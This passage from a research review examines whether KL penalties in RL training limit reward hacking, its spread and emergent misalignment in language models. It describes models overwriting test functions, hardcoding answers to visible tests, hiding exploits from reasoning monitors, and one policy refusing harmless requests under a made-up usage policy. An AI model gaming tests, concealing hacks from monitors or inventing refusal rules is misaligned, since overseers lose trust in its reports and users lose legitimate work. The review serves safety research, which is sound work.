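The fraction estimates how quickly the gradient changes along its own direction. This rate is large near a sharp peak. Adding the fraction pushes the policy towards places where the gradient is small, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of this push. In the GSM8K runs, $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$ were both 0.001, so the combined gradient equals $g_2$ under the published pseudocode.

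The second gradient adds little to the training time, because generating responses takes most of it. In the MATH runs, generation took 7.4 seconds per step, and the second gradient raised the update time from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds.

The theoretical argument links sharpness to errors in the proxy reward. Suppose the true reward can change by at most $L$ per unit of distance between responses. If two responses lie within a distance $\delta$ of each other, but their proxy rewards differ by more than $K$, where $K$ is greater than $L\delta$, the proxy must be wrong about how they compare. Let $P$ be the probability that two responses from the policy form such a pair. Then the proxy's loss at predicting preferences exceeds that of the true reward by at least

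$$2\,\big(\sigma(K) - \sigma(L\delta)\big)^2\,P$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Flatter regions lower the limit on how common such pairs can be. In the GSM8K runs with a judge, the size of the gradient did rise when hacking began, which fits the argument.

Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge gaps between their proof and language models. The proof assumes that the policy chooses from a continuous range of actions with Gaussian noise, whereas a language model picks discrete tokens. It also requires a measure of distance under which the true reward changes smoothly, but in mathematics changing a single digit can make a right answer wrong.

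Gradient regularisation also doesn't stop a policy from settling in a region that is flat but wrong, and could even favour one. This limitation matters more for exploits in code. A response that overwrites `run_tests()` may be in such a region, because almost any program then passes and small changes to the rest of the code hardly affect the reward. The researchers saw no such failure in their experiments, but they didn't test environments with this kind of loophole.

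### Stronger judges

The best evidence against relying on the penalty is in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). Liu, Yu and colleagues treated GPT-OSS-120B as the source of true reward and fine-tuned smaller models to imitate its scores. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on general instructions against a 14-billion-parameter judge, with the KL coefficient β set to 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The policies showed similar reward hacking at every value.

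Their highest coefficient was twice the one that prevented the collapse on GSM8K, but the two aren't directly comparable. Liu, Yu and colleagues used standard GRPO and Ackermann and colleagues used Dr. GRPO, so the same β can restrain the two policies by different amounts. The difference between the tasks may matter more. The GSM8K judge could compare responses with the correct answer, so the policy had to write something odd to fool it. A judge of open-ended writing has no correct answer to compare with and probably makes more errors on ordinary text, where the penalty has little effect.

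Larger judges delayed the hacking in this study but didn't prevent it. Giving the 14-billion-parameter judge a rubric for each prompt didn't prevent it either, although the judge then agreed slightly more often with GPT-OSS-120B.

Rubrics can also create loopholes. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs with the stronger judge, three frontier models using the rubrics preferred the trained policy to the starting model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, the same models preferred the starting model on 78.4% of prompts. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, so the policy learned to write longer, more complete answers that were also less accurate.

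When hacking begins depends heavily on the judge's weakness. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added known biases to a 27-billion-parameter judge by giving a bonus for a chosen feature, and trained Qwen3-4B on the judge's scores. On health questions, the model began exploiting a bonus for blessing phrases at step 68 and one for praising its own answer at step 460. In two of the eight settings, it never exploited the bonus.

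Features that tended to appear in good answers early in training led to hacking sooner, perhaps because training on the real task also made them more common. Wang and colleagues say their objective includes a KL penalty, but they don't vary the penalty. Their results suggest that any test of β with a learned scorer should keep the scorer's weaknesses fixed, since these alone changed the onset of hacking almost sevenfold.

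Such a test would also need to rule out slower learning as the explanation for less hacking. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which proposes a different remedy, checks for this by tracking the full training reward. It also scores the policy every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family.

But a stronger judge doesn't guarantee a reliable measure of true reward. Liu, Yu and colleagues also trained judges on GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning so that they would reason before giving a score. Policies trained against these judges earned high scores from GPT-OSS-120B itself, with most of the improvement coming after about 700 to 1,000 steps. When the researchers read the Llama policy's responses, they found that it refused harmless requests, made up a usage policy that forbade them, and then praised its own refusal. Such responses also earned high marks from GPT-4.1 on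 a public creative writing benchmark, where the 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5.

Those runs had no KL penalty. The starting model would very rarely refuse to write an essay about good habits, so a penalty might have had more effect here than it did with the weaker judges. The researchers varied β only with a judge that didn't reason.

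## Do exploits spread further without the penalty?

There is less evidence on whether the KL penalty limits the spread of an exploit than on whether it delays its onset. Researchers have varied β while measuring spread between prompts, but only in a tiny model. The few scores for broader misbehaviour at different values of β are inconsistent. No one seems to have published a comparison for spread between tasks.

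### From one prompt to another

In theory, the best policy under a KL penalty keeps exploits at the same share of accepted responses as in the reference model. Li and colleagues measured how far ordinary training departs from this by training a transformer with about 100,000 parameters to multiply single digits, a task small enough to calculate every probability exactly. There were 64 problems, from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9, and 100 possible answers, from 00 to 99.

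On every problem, the checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. The researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer, from a different one for each problem to one string that passed on every problem. This changed the pattern of the checker's errors but not their number. Before reinforcement learning, the model gave the correct answer about 44% of the time and had seen a few examples of the accepted wrong answers.

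The outcome measure was the wrong answer's share of the accepted probability, averaged over the 64 problems, which started at 0.128. When each problem had its own wrong answer, the share fell to an average of 0.025 after training without a penalty, and accuracy ended at 97.4%. When all the problems shared one wrong answer, the share rose to an average of 0.160, and accuracy ended at 84.0%.

The fall to 0.025 is reliable because the share dropped in all ten runs. The ten runs behind the rise to 0.160 varied too much to establish a reliable increase. Their final shares ranged from 0.02 to 0.56, and only half ended above their starting point. Without the run that reached 0.56, the average would be 0.11, slightly below the starting value.

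The pattern arises because all the problems share parameters, so making a string more likely on one problem tends to make it more likely on the others. On problems where the string passes, training raises its probability in proportion to $1 - V$, where $V$ is the policy's pass rate, because the string did better than the average answer. Training lowers the probability in proportion to $V$ on problems where the string fails.

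Suppose the model gives the string the same probability on every problem, all problems influence each other equally, and 32 of the 64 accept it. At the start, $V$ is about 0.475, so the upward pushes total 32 × 0.525 = 16.8, the downward ones total 32 × 0.475 = 15.2, and the string gains slightly. When $V$ reaches 0.9, the totals are 3.2 and 28.8, and the string loses heavily. Under these assumptions, a wrong answer gains only while the share of problems that accept it is higher than the pass rate. The number of problems pushing the string down falls from 63 if only one accepts it to zero if they all do.

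In the real model, the share must be weighted by where the model already tends to produce the string. Li and colleagues also found that other influences between problems were about as large as this one, so the rule suggests a direction but doesn't predict the final figure.

A control experiment supports the explanation. Each problem had its own copy of the transformer, so learning on one could not affect another. The number of problems sharing a wrong answer then made almost no difference. Even when all 64 problems shared the same wrong answer, that answer's share fell by 0.09 and accuracy reached 95.9%.

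Whether an exploit's share grows or shrinks also depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The table shows the average change in that share from its starting value, in runs without a KL penalty. Every run used the Adam optimizer, and "exact" means the researchers calculated the gradient over all possible answers instead of sampling some.

| Gradient and learning rate | Each problem has its own wrong answer | All problems share one |
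|---|---|---|
| Exact, 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.051 |
| Exact, 0.001 | −0.102 | +0.028 |
| Exact, 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 |
| Exact, 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 |
| Sampled GRPO, 0.0003 | −0.102 | −0.032 |
| Sampled GRPO, 0.001 | −0.098 | +0.623 |

At every learning rate tested, the shared wrong answer did better than the separate ones. But with the same model and checker, training could suppress a shared exploit or let it take over, depending on the learning rate, which is unrelated to the penalty. The headline figures come from the 0.001 row because the researchers chose the smallest learning rate that nearly maximised the checker's reward.

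The researchers tested six values of β in this environment. When each problem had its own wrong answer, β = 0.3 kept the exploit's share at its starting value, whereas training would otherwise have reduced it. The same pull towards the reference model should also limit an exploit that training amplifies. However, the researchers ran the sweep only at a learning rate of 0.001, where training without a penalty hardly amplified the shared answer on average. A better test of whether the penalty limits amplification would use 0.003, where the share rose by 0.6.

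Some real loopholes work on every problem, such as overwriting `run_tests()`, while others, such as a missing test case, may let through only one wrong program on one problem. Li and colleagues suggest that this difference could explain why some studies find that reinforcement learning amplifies hacking and others find that it only preserves the hacking already present. They haven't tested the idea on full-sized language models.

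If this finding holds, developers should fix shared loopholes first. The researchers compared two repairs that removed the same number of errors from the checker. Accuracy reached 98.7% when they removed the wrong answer shared by all problems, and 90.9% when they removed the wrong answers specific to individual problems. At the higher learning rate of 0.003, the gap grew to 38 percentage points.

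### From one task to another

In *Countdown-Code*, a model can cheat on every number puzzle by editing the test file. The paper also shows how little cheating a model needs to see beforehand to learn to cheat itself. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the tests, a common way to prepare training data. Hacks could also pass, so about 1.2% of the kept examples, or fewer than 200, showed o4-mini cheating without being asked to.

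The researchers fine-tuned models on these examples and then applied GRPO. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, neither of which had learned to hack without the fine-tuning, ended with hack rates above 96%. The Qwen2.5 model reached that rate when it always picked the most likely next token, and 85% with ordinary sampling. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, and two smaller models stayed below 20%. When the researchers removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, its hack rate stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning.

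The trained models then attempted problems from HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions, where they could see at most three of the tests. A language model, GPT-5-nano, looked for solutions that simply returned the values the visible tests expected. Among solutions that passed those tests, the share that cheated this way rose from 4% in the original Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to 41% after full training, and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B. For Qwen3-8B, it was still 3% after fine-tuning and reached 17% only after reinforcement learning. On harder LeetCode problems, the final rates were between 10% and 14%.

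The models used a different trick on the new task. On the puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B had learned to replace the test function with one that always returned `True`. In a HumanEval problem, it was asked to find a number's largest divisor other than the number itself. The visible tests used 3 and 7, for which the answer is 1, so the model wrote a function that always returned 1. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general tendency to exploit tests. The measurements depend on GPT-5-nano's judgement, though, and its agreement with human reviewers ranged from moderate to substantial.

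These results can't show whether a KL penalty would have limited the transfer. The paper's hyperparameter table lists the learning rate, batch size and number of responses per prompt, but no KL coefficient, and the experiments don't vary it.

Some indirect evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers reduced the reward for detected hacks during training. The cheating rate of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode, so reducing hacking on the training task also reduced it on other tasks. A KL penalty might do the same if it lowered the hack rate in training, but Damani and colleagues found that a β of up to 0.01 did not lower that rate on these puzzles.

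*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (Yudelson and Ivanov, 2026) shows how far hacking can transfer without a KL penalty. Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5, a large open model, in a varied set of hackable coding environments. The environments called for many different exploits, which neither the prompts nor any earlier fine-tuning described. GPT-OSS still found one that worked in nearly all of them. It replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always signalled success.

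Both models then tried to hack much more often than before in environments they had not trained on, including one where they could cheat at chess. But they often tried the first exploit they came up with and gave up if it failed, and they missed loopholes the researchers considered obvious. They also hacked far less outside software engineering. Yudelson and Ivanov think the models had learned a collection of tricks and a mild preference for using them, not a general drive to seek reward. There was no matching run with a penalty, so it is impossible to say whether a penalty would have changed this. The runs do show that setting β = 0 doesn't by itself make hacking transfer everywhere.

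### Into broader misalignment

The most worrying form of spread is emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) reported it in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave models knowledge of certain exploits, through synthetic documents or the prompt, and then trained them in real Anthropic coding environments where the exploits worked. The models learned to hack and, according to Yudelson and Ivanov's summary, became consistently misaligned across the study's tests, which covered sabotage, cooperation with malicious users and pretending to be aligned. Preventing the hacking reduced the misalignment. So did varied safety training and inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that it may hack, so that hacking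 is no longer disobedience.

This result is not evidence about the KL penalty. Golechha and colleagues, who reproduced the experiment with open models, write that they don't know the details of Anthropic's training system. In a later study, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) says it is not publicly known whether the leading laboratories use KL penalties.

The reproduction by Golechha and colleagues does include scores at different values of β. The overall score combines several tests, with most of the misbehaviour appearing in the two on disrupting a monitor and framing a colleague. The most useful pairs are these:

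| Model and hints in the prompt | β | Overall score | Disrupts the monitor | Frames a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-7B, detailed English | 0 | 4.0% | 1% | 18% |
| Olmo-7B, detailed English | 0.02 | 4.3% | 2% | 18% |
| Olmo-32B, style labelled "sutl" | 0 | 8.6% | 27% | 24% |
| Olmo-32B, style labelled "sutl" | 0.1 | 4.4% | 10% | 16% |

The Olmo-7B pair shows no effect of the penalty. In the Olmo-32B pair, the score is about twice as high without the penalty, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. Golechha and colleagues list these two scores because they were among the three highest in a sweep of prompt styles and β values, so the runs with the same prompt style at β = 0.005 and 0.02 scored no more than 4.4%. If a stronger penalty steadily reduced misalignment, β = 0.1 would have given the lowest score of the four runs, but it didn't.

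Runs with identical settings also vary a lot. In the experiments with synthetic documents, two Olmo-7B runs that differed only in their random seed scored 12.8% and 10.0%, and framed a colleague in 65% and 39% of cases. Another pair, from the runs that combined the documents with the prompt, scored 10.1% and 14.8%, a larger gap than the 4.2 points between the two Olmo-32B runs in the table. The only such pair for Olmo-32B was closer overall, at 6.3% and 5.7%, but its rates of framing a colleague differed by 10 points. With one run at each β, the difference in the table could easily be chance.

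The choice of checkpoint, the saved version of the model used for testing, adds more uncertainty. For most runs, the researchers hand-picked a checkpoint from just after hacking peaked, which leaves room for judgement. This is a reasonable way to compare models at a similar stage, but hacking started sooner at lower β, so the checkpoints may come after different amounts of training. Scores at regular intervals, which the researchers published for one run, would show whether the ranking of two β values depends on when the models are tested.

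A strong penalty could lower the misalignment score simply by reducing hacking. That would be a real benefit, but it would not show that the penalty limits spread. Testing for spread requires comparing runs with similar hack rates. The Olmo-7B runs at β = 0 and 0.02 are the fairer comparison because their hack rates were similar, and their misalignment scores were almost the same.

Even a reliable difference could have a cause other than hacking, because reinforcement learning can change a model's behaviour in other ways. The prompted experiments have no baseline at β = 0 with the exploits disabled, so any extra misalignment without the penalty might come from hacking or from general drift that the penalty would have limited. Drift is a realistic explanation, because one Olmo-7B model in the synthetic-document experiments became slightly more misaligned even with the exploits disabled.

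Golechha and colleagues lean towards thinking that dropping the penalty increases misalignment. They connect this to how openly the models reasoned about their hacks. UK AISI's follow-up found misalignment rates about three times as high in models whose visible reasoning matched their actions.

Yudelson and Ivanov's runs don't fit a simple rule. With no penalty and plenty of hacking, their models scored close to zero on almost all the misalignment tests, including the six from the Anthropic study. Kimi sometimes failed the monitor-disruption test, but it had also done so before training. The researchers tried to provoke misalignment by telling GPT-OSS during training that hacking was evil and forbidden, but it soon went back to hacking and became no more misaligned. Both models do become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful examples. Yudelson and Ivanov mention the missing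 KL penalty as one possible reason for their result, but based on the UK findings, we would expect more misalignment without a penalty.

### What fine-tuning experiments add

The clearest evidence that a KL penalty can limit broad misalignment comes from supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates fixed examples instead of earning a reward. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on subtly harmful answers in four fields, with and without a KL penalty for diverging from the original model. They measured misaligned answers to general questions and to new questions from the same field as the training data.

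| Training examples | General questions, no penalty | General questions, with penalty | Same field, no penalty | Same field, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 51.6% | 25.7% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% | 2.2% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% | 1.6% | 51.7% | 35.8% |
| Security advice | 26.3% | 2.0% | 16.8% | 6.6% |

The penalty cut misalignment on general questions by more than 90% in every field, and misalignment within the field by 31% to 62%. So it limited the spread of misalignment more than it limited the behaviour the examples taught. Each figure comes from a single run, but the pattern is the same in all four fields.

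The penalty also kept the model from learning some harmless tasks. When the researchers swapped the meanings of arithmetic symbols, ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy, while the model with the penalty stayed at or near zero. That model did learn to answer questions in Faroese, a language that was probably rare in its training data, so the penalty doesn't block everything unfamiliar.

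These results may not carry over to reward hacking. The coefficient was 0.1, but it weighted the KL term against an imitation loss instead of a reward, so it isn't equivalent to β = 0.1 in GRPO. In reinforcement learning, the model also produces its own training examples, so when an exploit earns reward, it becomes more common in later examples. Kaczér and colleagues ran GRPO on school mathematics with and without a penalty, but they measured only accuracy, which was 87.7% with the penalty and 90.7% without.

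Another difficulty is that an ordinary KL penalty applies only to responses to the training prompts. A model that trains on coding problems incurs no direct penalty for changing how it would answer a question about its goals. The penalty can affect those answers only through parameters the model uses for both tasks. This evidently happened in the fine-tuning experiments, where the KL term also covered only the training examples.

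Other researchers have applied the penalty directly to the behaviour they wanted to preserve. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* describes models that gave bad medical advice but answered other questions normally, because a KL term kept their behaviour in other fields close to the original. Without such a term, models tend to become misaligned in general. The follow-up paper, *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, finds that general misalignment is a more stable and efficient solution to learn than narrow misalignment. *Selective Generalization*, by Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, compares seven ways to prevent this spread and finds that a simple KL penalty on examples of aligned behaviour did better than more sophisticated methods.

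The protection may not last after the penalty is removed. Kaczér and colleagues cite work by Soligo and others in which narrowly misaligned models became broadly misaligned after very little further training without the KL penalty.

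## How the penalty changes what a model's visible reasoning says

A developer worried about reward hacking might restore the KL penalty and use a monitor, usually another language model, to check the visible reasoning for signs of cheating. But the penalty can make the monitor less effective. In experiments at the UK AI Security Institute, models trained with the penalty still learned to hack, but their reasoning more often described an honest attempt at the problem. A monitor that reads only the reasoning would miss such hacks.

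### Honest reasoning, then a hack

In transcripts from their March 2026 study, Golechha and colleagues noticed that some models worked through an algorithm in their reasoning and then submitted one of the three test exploits, even though the system prompt had told them that their reasoning must match their output. The researchers suspected that the KL penalty contributed to this mismatch because two runs of Olmo-32B differed only in the penalty's coefficient, β, and the reasoning was unfaithful more often at 0.02 than at zero.

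Two runs of Olmo-7B showed the same difference, but they are weaker evidence. Golechha and colleagues later told a reader that Olmo-7B had not learned to hack at β = 0 in their main experiments, which is hard to reconcile with the similar hack rates in these two runs. Because they had so few runs, they did not claim that the penalty caused the unfaithful reasoning.

The same three researchers tested the idea in a June follow-up, *Preliminary investigation*. UK AISI again described the exploits in the prompt, asked the models not to use them, and chose problems that the models solved less than 2% of the time. A language model compared each response's reasoning with its code. It counted the reasoning as unfaithful if the tested model hacked without mentioning it, or planned a hack and didn't carry it out.

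The researchers trained Olmo-32B with and without the penalty, using three random seeds for each and keeping everything else the same. The models learned to hack in both settings, and their reasoning was consistently less faithful with the penalty. If the penalty made no difference, all three penalised runs would still be less faithful than the other three one time in 20. UK AISI presents the Olmo results as curves and gives no average rates, so the size of the effect is hard to state precisely.

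Qwen2.5-32B had a single run in each setting. About 70% of its reasoning was unfaithful without the penalty, and nearly 100% with it. The researchers suggest that earlier fine-tuning on correct solutions to similar problems had given Qwen a strong tendency to describe honest work.

Dropping the penalty therefore doesn't guarantee faithful reasoning. In another example from the March study, Olmo-32B learned about the exploits from both synthetic documents and the prompt. It hacked without mentioning the exploits, even though β was zero in the document-based training pipeline. That result relies on a keyword search, which can miss a hack described in other words and count one that the model mentions only to reject. The language-model monitor in the June study should do better, but UK AISI doesn't report comparing the monitor's verdicts with human labels.

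### A reward for resembling the reference model

GRPO's penalty applies to the reasoning as well as the final code. For a given policy, it has the same average effect as adding this amount to the reward for each token:

$$-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\,|\,x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{ref}(y_t\,|\,x,y_{<t})}$$

Here $y_t$ is the token, $x$ is the prompt, and $y_{<t}$ is everything the model has written so far. If the policy assigns a token a probability of 50% and the reference model assigns it 1%, the penalty for that token is 0.078 at β = 0.02. The penalty is zero if both models assign the token the same probability.

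Although the penalty made up only about 2% to 3% of the total loss, the quantity that training minimises, it can still determine the content of the reasoning because the tests check only the code. Suppose two responses use the same exploit to end the program early, one after openly planning to do so and the other after discussing an algorithm. Both pass, so they earn the same reward and have the same advantage, and any difference in how training treats them comes from the penalty.

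A β too small to prevent hacking can still change the reasoning, because the penalty on the exploit competes with a large reward for passing the tests, while no such reward favours an honest account of the exploit. UK AISI also cites Vassoyan and colleagues (2025), who found that a KL term contributing just 1% of the loss was enough to bias a model and limit its exploration.

The penalty doesn't always favour unfaithful reasoning, because the reference model also rarely hacks after describing an honest attempt. Suppose its reasoning describes an honest attempt in 99% of responses, and 2% of those responses hack. In the other 1%, its reasoning describes an exploit, and half of those responses hack. Unfaithful hacks then make up 1.98% of all responses and faithful ones 0.5%. If both kinds earn the same reward, the best policy under the penalty keeps them in the same ratio, so about 80% of its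 hacks would be unfaithful. If the reference model hacks after only 0.1% of its honest-sounding reasoning, that share falls to about 17%. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that the penalty should favour unfaithful reasoning most for exploits that the reference model could easily produce after ordinary reasoning.

UK AISI also measured the divergence on reasoning and code tokens separately. The divergence on reasoning tokens was much lower in a run with unfaithful reasoning than in one where the researchers rewarded faithfulness. This fits their explanation, but the reasoning could also have stayed close to the reference model's for another reason. The runs that varied β are better evidence that the penalty was responsible.

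The researchers also considered memorisation as an explanation. The same three exploits worked on every problem, so a model could learn to produce one automatically and stop reasoning about it. They doubt that memorisation is enough by itself, because Olmo-32B, trained without the penalty, had the same exploits available and reasoned about them openly. They prefer the explanation that the penalty makes the model less likely to use the words with which it would otherwise describe the hack.

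Memorisation and the penalty could also work together. Once a model can produce a hack automatically, it can stop describing the hack in its reasoning without losing any reward. A reader of the March study by Golechha and colleagues tested one of the released models with all its reasoning removed, and it still hacked in all 20 samples. In the responses the reader checked, the model could no longer make a reasonable attempt at the problem but still carried out the hack correctly.

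### Exploits that require written reasoning

An exploit that takes several steps to work out should behave differently. If the model has to write out its plan in order to find the exploit, the reward for passing the tests also reinforces the plan. UK AISI expects this reward to outweigh the penalty, and sets out the possible cases as follows:

| Does an exploit exist? | Can the model find it without written reasoning? | KL penalty | Expected result |
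|---|---|---|---|
| No | Either | Either | No hacking |
| Yes | No | Either | Hacking with faithful reasoning |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Hacking with unfaithful reasoning |
| Yes | Yes | No | Hacking with mostly faithful reasoning, though this can drift |

The June experiments test only the last two rows, and the Qwen run without a penalty is an exception to the last row. UK AISI did not train a model on an exploit that required written reasoning.

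Some evidence for the second row comes from models that had already finished training. Dhoot repeated an experiment by Emmons and colleagues on eleven models, giving them hints about the answers to questions. The models readily followed simple hints, even wrong ones. When a hint required real computation to use, they had to write that computation out. This supports the idea that difficult steps tend to appear in the reasoning, but it doesn't test whether they would remain there under a KL penalty.

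Many real exploits may be too simple for this protection to work. UK AISI gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini environments with known loopholes and had them respond without reasoning. The models could almost always come up with the exploit. This test measures what the models can do when asked, and the researchers note that safety training would usually stop them from using the exploits.

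Future models will probably be able to carry out more exploits without written reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that base models that predict text better can do more without written reasoning, and that some architecture changes have the same effect. Future models may therefore be able to do some planning steps silently that current models have to write down.

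### Ways to make the reasoning more faithful

UK AISI calls dropping the penalty an obvious solution, but warns that the reasoning might then become hard for people to read. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Koller, 2026) gives a theoretical reason for this concern. RLVR can let a model's reasoning drift without limit into strange or seemingly nonsensical language. In experiments, the drift appears when the task requires reasoning that the base model couldn't already do. Koller also proves that limiting the drift limits the expected reward.

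So a developer who monitors a model's reasoning may miss an exploit with or without the penalty. Reasoning trained with the penalty may be easy to read but leave out the exploit, while reasoning trained without it may describe the exploit in language that a monitor can't follow. The June runs compare only faithfulness, so they can't establish which problem would be worse in longer training.

In the first of two other changes, the researchers applied the penalty only to the final code and left the reasoning free to change. This roughly halved the rate of unfaithful reasoning, so penalizing the reasoning tokens was an important cause but not the only one.

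*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* suggests a possible reason why some unfaithfulness remained. It found that models trained to produce safe-looking outputs can also learn to produce safe-looking reasoning, even when the training monitor never sees the reasoning. Similarly, a penalty that keeps the code close to the reference model's might also affect the reasoning, since the same parameters produce both. UK AISI did not test this explanation.

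The other change was to subtract 0.5 points when the monitor judged the reasoning unfaithful. This made the reasoning almost entirely faithful. The model still had an incentive to hack, because a successful hack earned 4 points if the reasoning disclosed it and 3.5 if the reasoning hid it.

The researchers are cautious about this result because optimising reasoning directly can have side effects. A model might learn to write whatever satisfies the monitor instead of an accurate account. The same language model provided the training signal and measured the improvement, so the experiment can't rule this out. A different monitor, or human readers, would be a better check.

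Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an alternative that doesn't use a monitor during training. They add a training stage that rewards reasoning for having high mutual information with the model's output, a statistical measure of how much one reveals about the other. They tested this on three kinds of model that they had deliberately made harder to monitor, by compressing the reasoning, training against a monitor or fine-tuning on synthetic documents. Monitoring improved for all three. None of these methods involved a KL penalty, so the added stage still needs testing on the problem that UK AISI found.

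### Faithful reasoning and broader misalignment

On tests of broader misbehaviour like those in the March study, models that hacked with faithful reasoning had about three times the misalignment rate of models that hacked with unfaithful reasoning.

The misalignment rate was higher for a model trained without the KL penalty, and also for one trained with both the penalty and the deduction for unfaithfulness. The second model separates the effect of faithfulness from that of the penalty. The higher rate seems to be connected to the reasoning itself, because restoring the penalty should have prevented it if the only cause were the model drifting without the penalty.

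UK AISI suggests that a model may internalise bad behaviour more deeply when it reasons about it openly. A hack that the model doesn't mention in its reasoning might be closer to a memorised trick and have less effect on its behaviour elsewhere. If so, restoring the penalty might reduce broader misalignment but make the remaining hacks harder to catch.

Another, simpler explanation is that the tests miss more misalignment in models that don't say what they are doing, a possibility Golechha and colleagues raise in the March study. At least one of their tests, which gives the model a chance to disrupt a monitor, includes a scratchpad where the model can write its reasoning. A model that has learned to keep its written reasoning ordinary might give the judge less evidence of bad intent, even if its intentions are the same. Scoring only the model's actions would help separate the two explanations.

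Other results don't fit the link between open reasoning and misalignment. In the March study, Olmo-7B's misalignment scores were nearly the same with and without the penalty, although its reasoning was much less faithful with it. The two models that Yudelson and Ivanov trained without a penalty showed almost no broader misalignment, yet they differed in how openly they reasoned. In most of its hacks, GPT-OSS-120B wrote something like "but we can cheat" and then reasoned at length about how. Kimi K2.5 never wrote explicitly that it was going to cheat, even when it took several steps to read the hidden tests.

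This omission doesn't necessarily make Kimi's reasoning unfaithful. A model can describe every step of a hack without calling it cheating, and a monitor could still recognise the hack. But the omission is another reason not to treat the KL penalty as the only cause of hacks that are hard to spot in the reasoning.

### Relevance to production training

The June study is small, and UK AISI calls it preliminary. The training used three easily memorised exploits, which the prompt described in advance, and the main comparison covers two models. The researchers also re-examined GPT-OSS and found that it had learned to write two separate passages of reasoning and describe the hack in only one. They attribute this to OpenAI's earlier training of the model. Such a response doesn't fit well under a simple label of faithful or unfaithful.

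No one seems to have published an independent replication of the KL result since June. The closest later evidence comes from Google, which studied direct training pressure on reasoning instead of a KL penalty. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Signs of hacking in the solutions increased by 26% in relative terms, while hacking-related words in the reasoning fell by 61%. In a comparable run without this pressure, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

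Google's result supports the idea that pressure on reasoning can make a model describe its hacks less often. It doesn't show that a KL penalty would have the same effect in a large production run, where the pressure is indirect and the environments contain many kinds of task.

Some of the necessary conditions exist in production. The three exploits also worked in the Anthropic environments MacDiarmid and colleagues used. But developers may have removed simple exploits since then, and they may or may not use a KL penalty. Other methods can put similar pressure on reasoning, such as on-policy distillation, which trains a model to match a teacher's probabilities on text the model itself wrote.

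Developers can also put pressure on reasoning by mistake. OpenAI discovered that it had graded the reasoning in some training and concluded that this probably had no substantial effects. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* finds the evidence mostly reassuring, though the reviewer says the evidence removes only 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

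Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected. Their results don't identify KL penalties as a cause. UK AISI argues that companies claiming not to optimise their models' reasoning should disclose whether they apply KL penalties or other indirect rewards to that reasoning, so that this possible cause can be investigated.

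## Variants of the penalty: how it is computed and where it is applied

Even if a company disclosed that it trained with a KL penalty, outsiders would still need to know which kind. Training code has to estimate the divergence from samples, and some common estimators pull the policy back toward the reference model only weakly or not at all. Developers can also replace the reference model during training or apply the penalty to only part of the text. The penalty can therefore constrain two runs very differently even if they use the same penalty coefficient β, and comparing one version with β = 0 doesn't show what the other versions would do.

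### Estimators and where they go

The code computes a number for each sampled token and averages the results. Write $u = \pi_{ref}/\pi_\theta$ for the reference model's probability of a token divided by the policy's. The usual estimators are

$$K1 = -\log u \qquad K2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log u)^2 \qquad K3 = u - 1 - \log u$$

According to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), OpenAI used the K1 estimator of the KL divergence to align InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, and *DeepSeekMath* used the K3 estimator. Both give the right divergence on average, but only K1 can be negative for a single token.

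Suppose the reference model gives an honest solution a probability of 99% and an exploit 1%, while the policy gives each 50%. K1 is then 3.91 for the exploit and −0.68 for the honest solution, while K3 is 2.93 and 0.30. Both average 1.61, the true divergence, but the K3 values are closer together, so K3 gives a better estimate from a small sample. K2 averages 3.94, which is far too high.

Tang and Munos (2025) explain in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that an accurate estimate of the KL divergence doesn't guarantee a correct update. The divergence depends on the policy through the ratio for each response and through how often the policy produces that response. Code that adds the estimate to the loss differentiates only the ratio. Code that applies the penalty to the reward subtracts β times the estimate, treated as a fixed number, which accounts only for how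 often the response appears. In general, neither method computes the whole gradient.

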